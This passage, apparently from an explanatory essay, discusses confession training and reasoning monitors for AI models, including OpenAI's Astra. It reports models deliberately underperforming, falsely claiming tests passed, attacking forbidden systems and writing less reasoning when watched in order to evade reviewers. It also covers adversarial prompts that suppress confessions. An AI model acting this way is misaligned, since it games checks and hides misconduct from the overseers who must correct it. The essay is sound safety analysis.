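Training also seemed to make one result worse. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to avoid the consequences of a high score. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline. An investigator would probably care a lot about the difference, because accidental and deliberate errors need different remedies.

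Another weakness is that the tests mostly tempted the model to misbehave, not to lie about it afterwards, so higher scores may reflect more thorough confessions rather than more honest ones. Thoroughness is useful too, but it might not last if the model had a strong incentive to lie. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, done with limited data and computing power.

The blogger abhishuoza repeated part of the work on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The model's confessions became more honest with training and stayed honest under several instructions that pressed it to look compliant. But under one explicitly adversarial instruction, it confessed to only about 3 percent of its failures. This is weak evidence, because the prompt had largely set up the cheating and moderators at the forum LessWrong rejected the post. Still, it is a reason to test whether a customer's instructions could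 stop a larger model from reporting honestly.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied models that researchers had deliberately given hidden bad traits. How often they confessed depended heavily on the question. A comparison model without such a trait also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, with details that came largely from the question's wording. These models had not been through OpenAI's confession training, but the result is good reason to check any confession against the log before acting on it.

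### Does immunity make sense for a model?

A promise of immunity gives a pilot one less reason to hide an error. A model has no job to lose, and although it could read such a promise in its instructions, its behaviour depends much more on what scored well in training. The closest equivalent to immunity for a model is therefore a rule about what may affect its training score.

Retraining a model also changes every copy that the developer updates, whereas retraining a pilot changes only that pilot. If the correction works, thousands of customers stop getting the same error at once. If the model learns to conceal errors instead, every updated copy does so, and there is no unaffected colleague to notice, as there would be with a pilot. Giving the model immunity for the error itself would make no sense, because the developer still has to fix it.

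A common proposal is to correct the behaviour without scoring the report or the visible reasoning. For example, if the coding agent confessed that it had falsely claimed its tests passed, the company would not lower its score for confessing. It could instead set new tasks in which the log shows whether the tests ran, and reward the agent only when its claims match the log.

This seems the best option when the result can be checked independently, but it helps much less when the reasoning is the only evidence. If a model deliberately does mediocre research, its work may look just like an honest attempt, and the developer has no separate outcome to score. The developer must then either leave the problem in place or penalise the reasoning that revealed it, which could make the next case undetectable.

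### Pressure that leaks through

Even a developer who keeps the rule may put indirect pressure on the reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how this can happen when a company catches some misconduct in real use, turns it into a test, and adjusts later models until they pass. The company has then selected for models that do well on whatever its reviewers can detect, even though no one has scored the reasoning. It does the same if it trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags.

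Training could also cause a model to hide errors indirectly, because the same network writes the reasoning, the answer and the confession, and changing one may change the others. If a model learns to write confident answers that omit its doubts, it may start omitting them from its reasoning too.

Astra's case shows that following the rule may not be enough, though it doesn't prove that pressure leaked into the reasoning. OpenAI says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and it is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the visible reasoning. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In one test, telling the model that a reviewer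 would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately less, which sometimes let it escape detection. Of these results, this one most resembles a pilot's "angel" performance.

OpenAI cautions that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its reviewers. It found no sign that Astra could hide useful reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company is still investigating what caused the change, which coincided with a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning. If that ability explains the change, visible reasoning may become less informative as models improve, whatever developers promise about scoring it.

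OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to Astra's architecture were not responsible. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, expresses doubt about this. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were more concerned about the precedent, because other companies might copy the design and take it further. One pointed out that reading the agents' reasoning had been one of the few ways to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

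The loss of visibility also makes Astra's good results harder to interpret. In the replayed Codex tasks, OpenAI's automated reviewer flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of Sol's. The reviewer relied on the models' reasoning, so part of the difference could come from Astra disclosing less in its reasoning. Tests that count actions are more convincing. In one set of extremely difficult hacking tasks, Sol attacked a forbidden system in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra never did. Astra's conduct has probably improved, but we can't tell from the flags by how much.

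OpenAI expects reviewers who see only actions to catch many highly destructive ones, such as deleting a customer's data. These reviewers would have far more trouble telling deliberate underperformance from an honest mistake.
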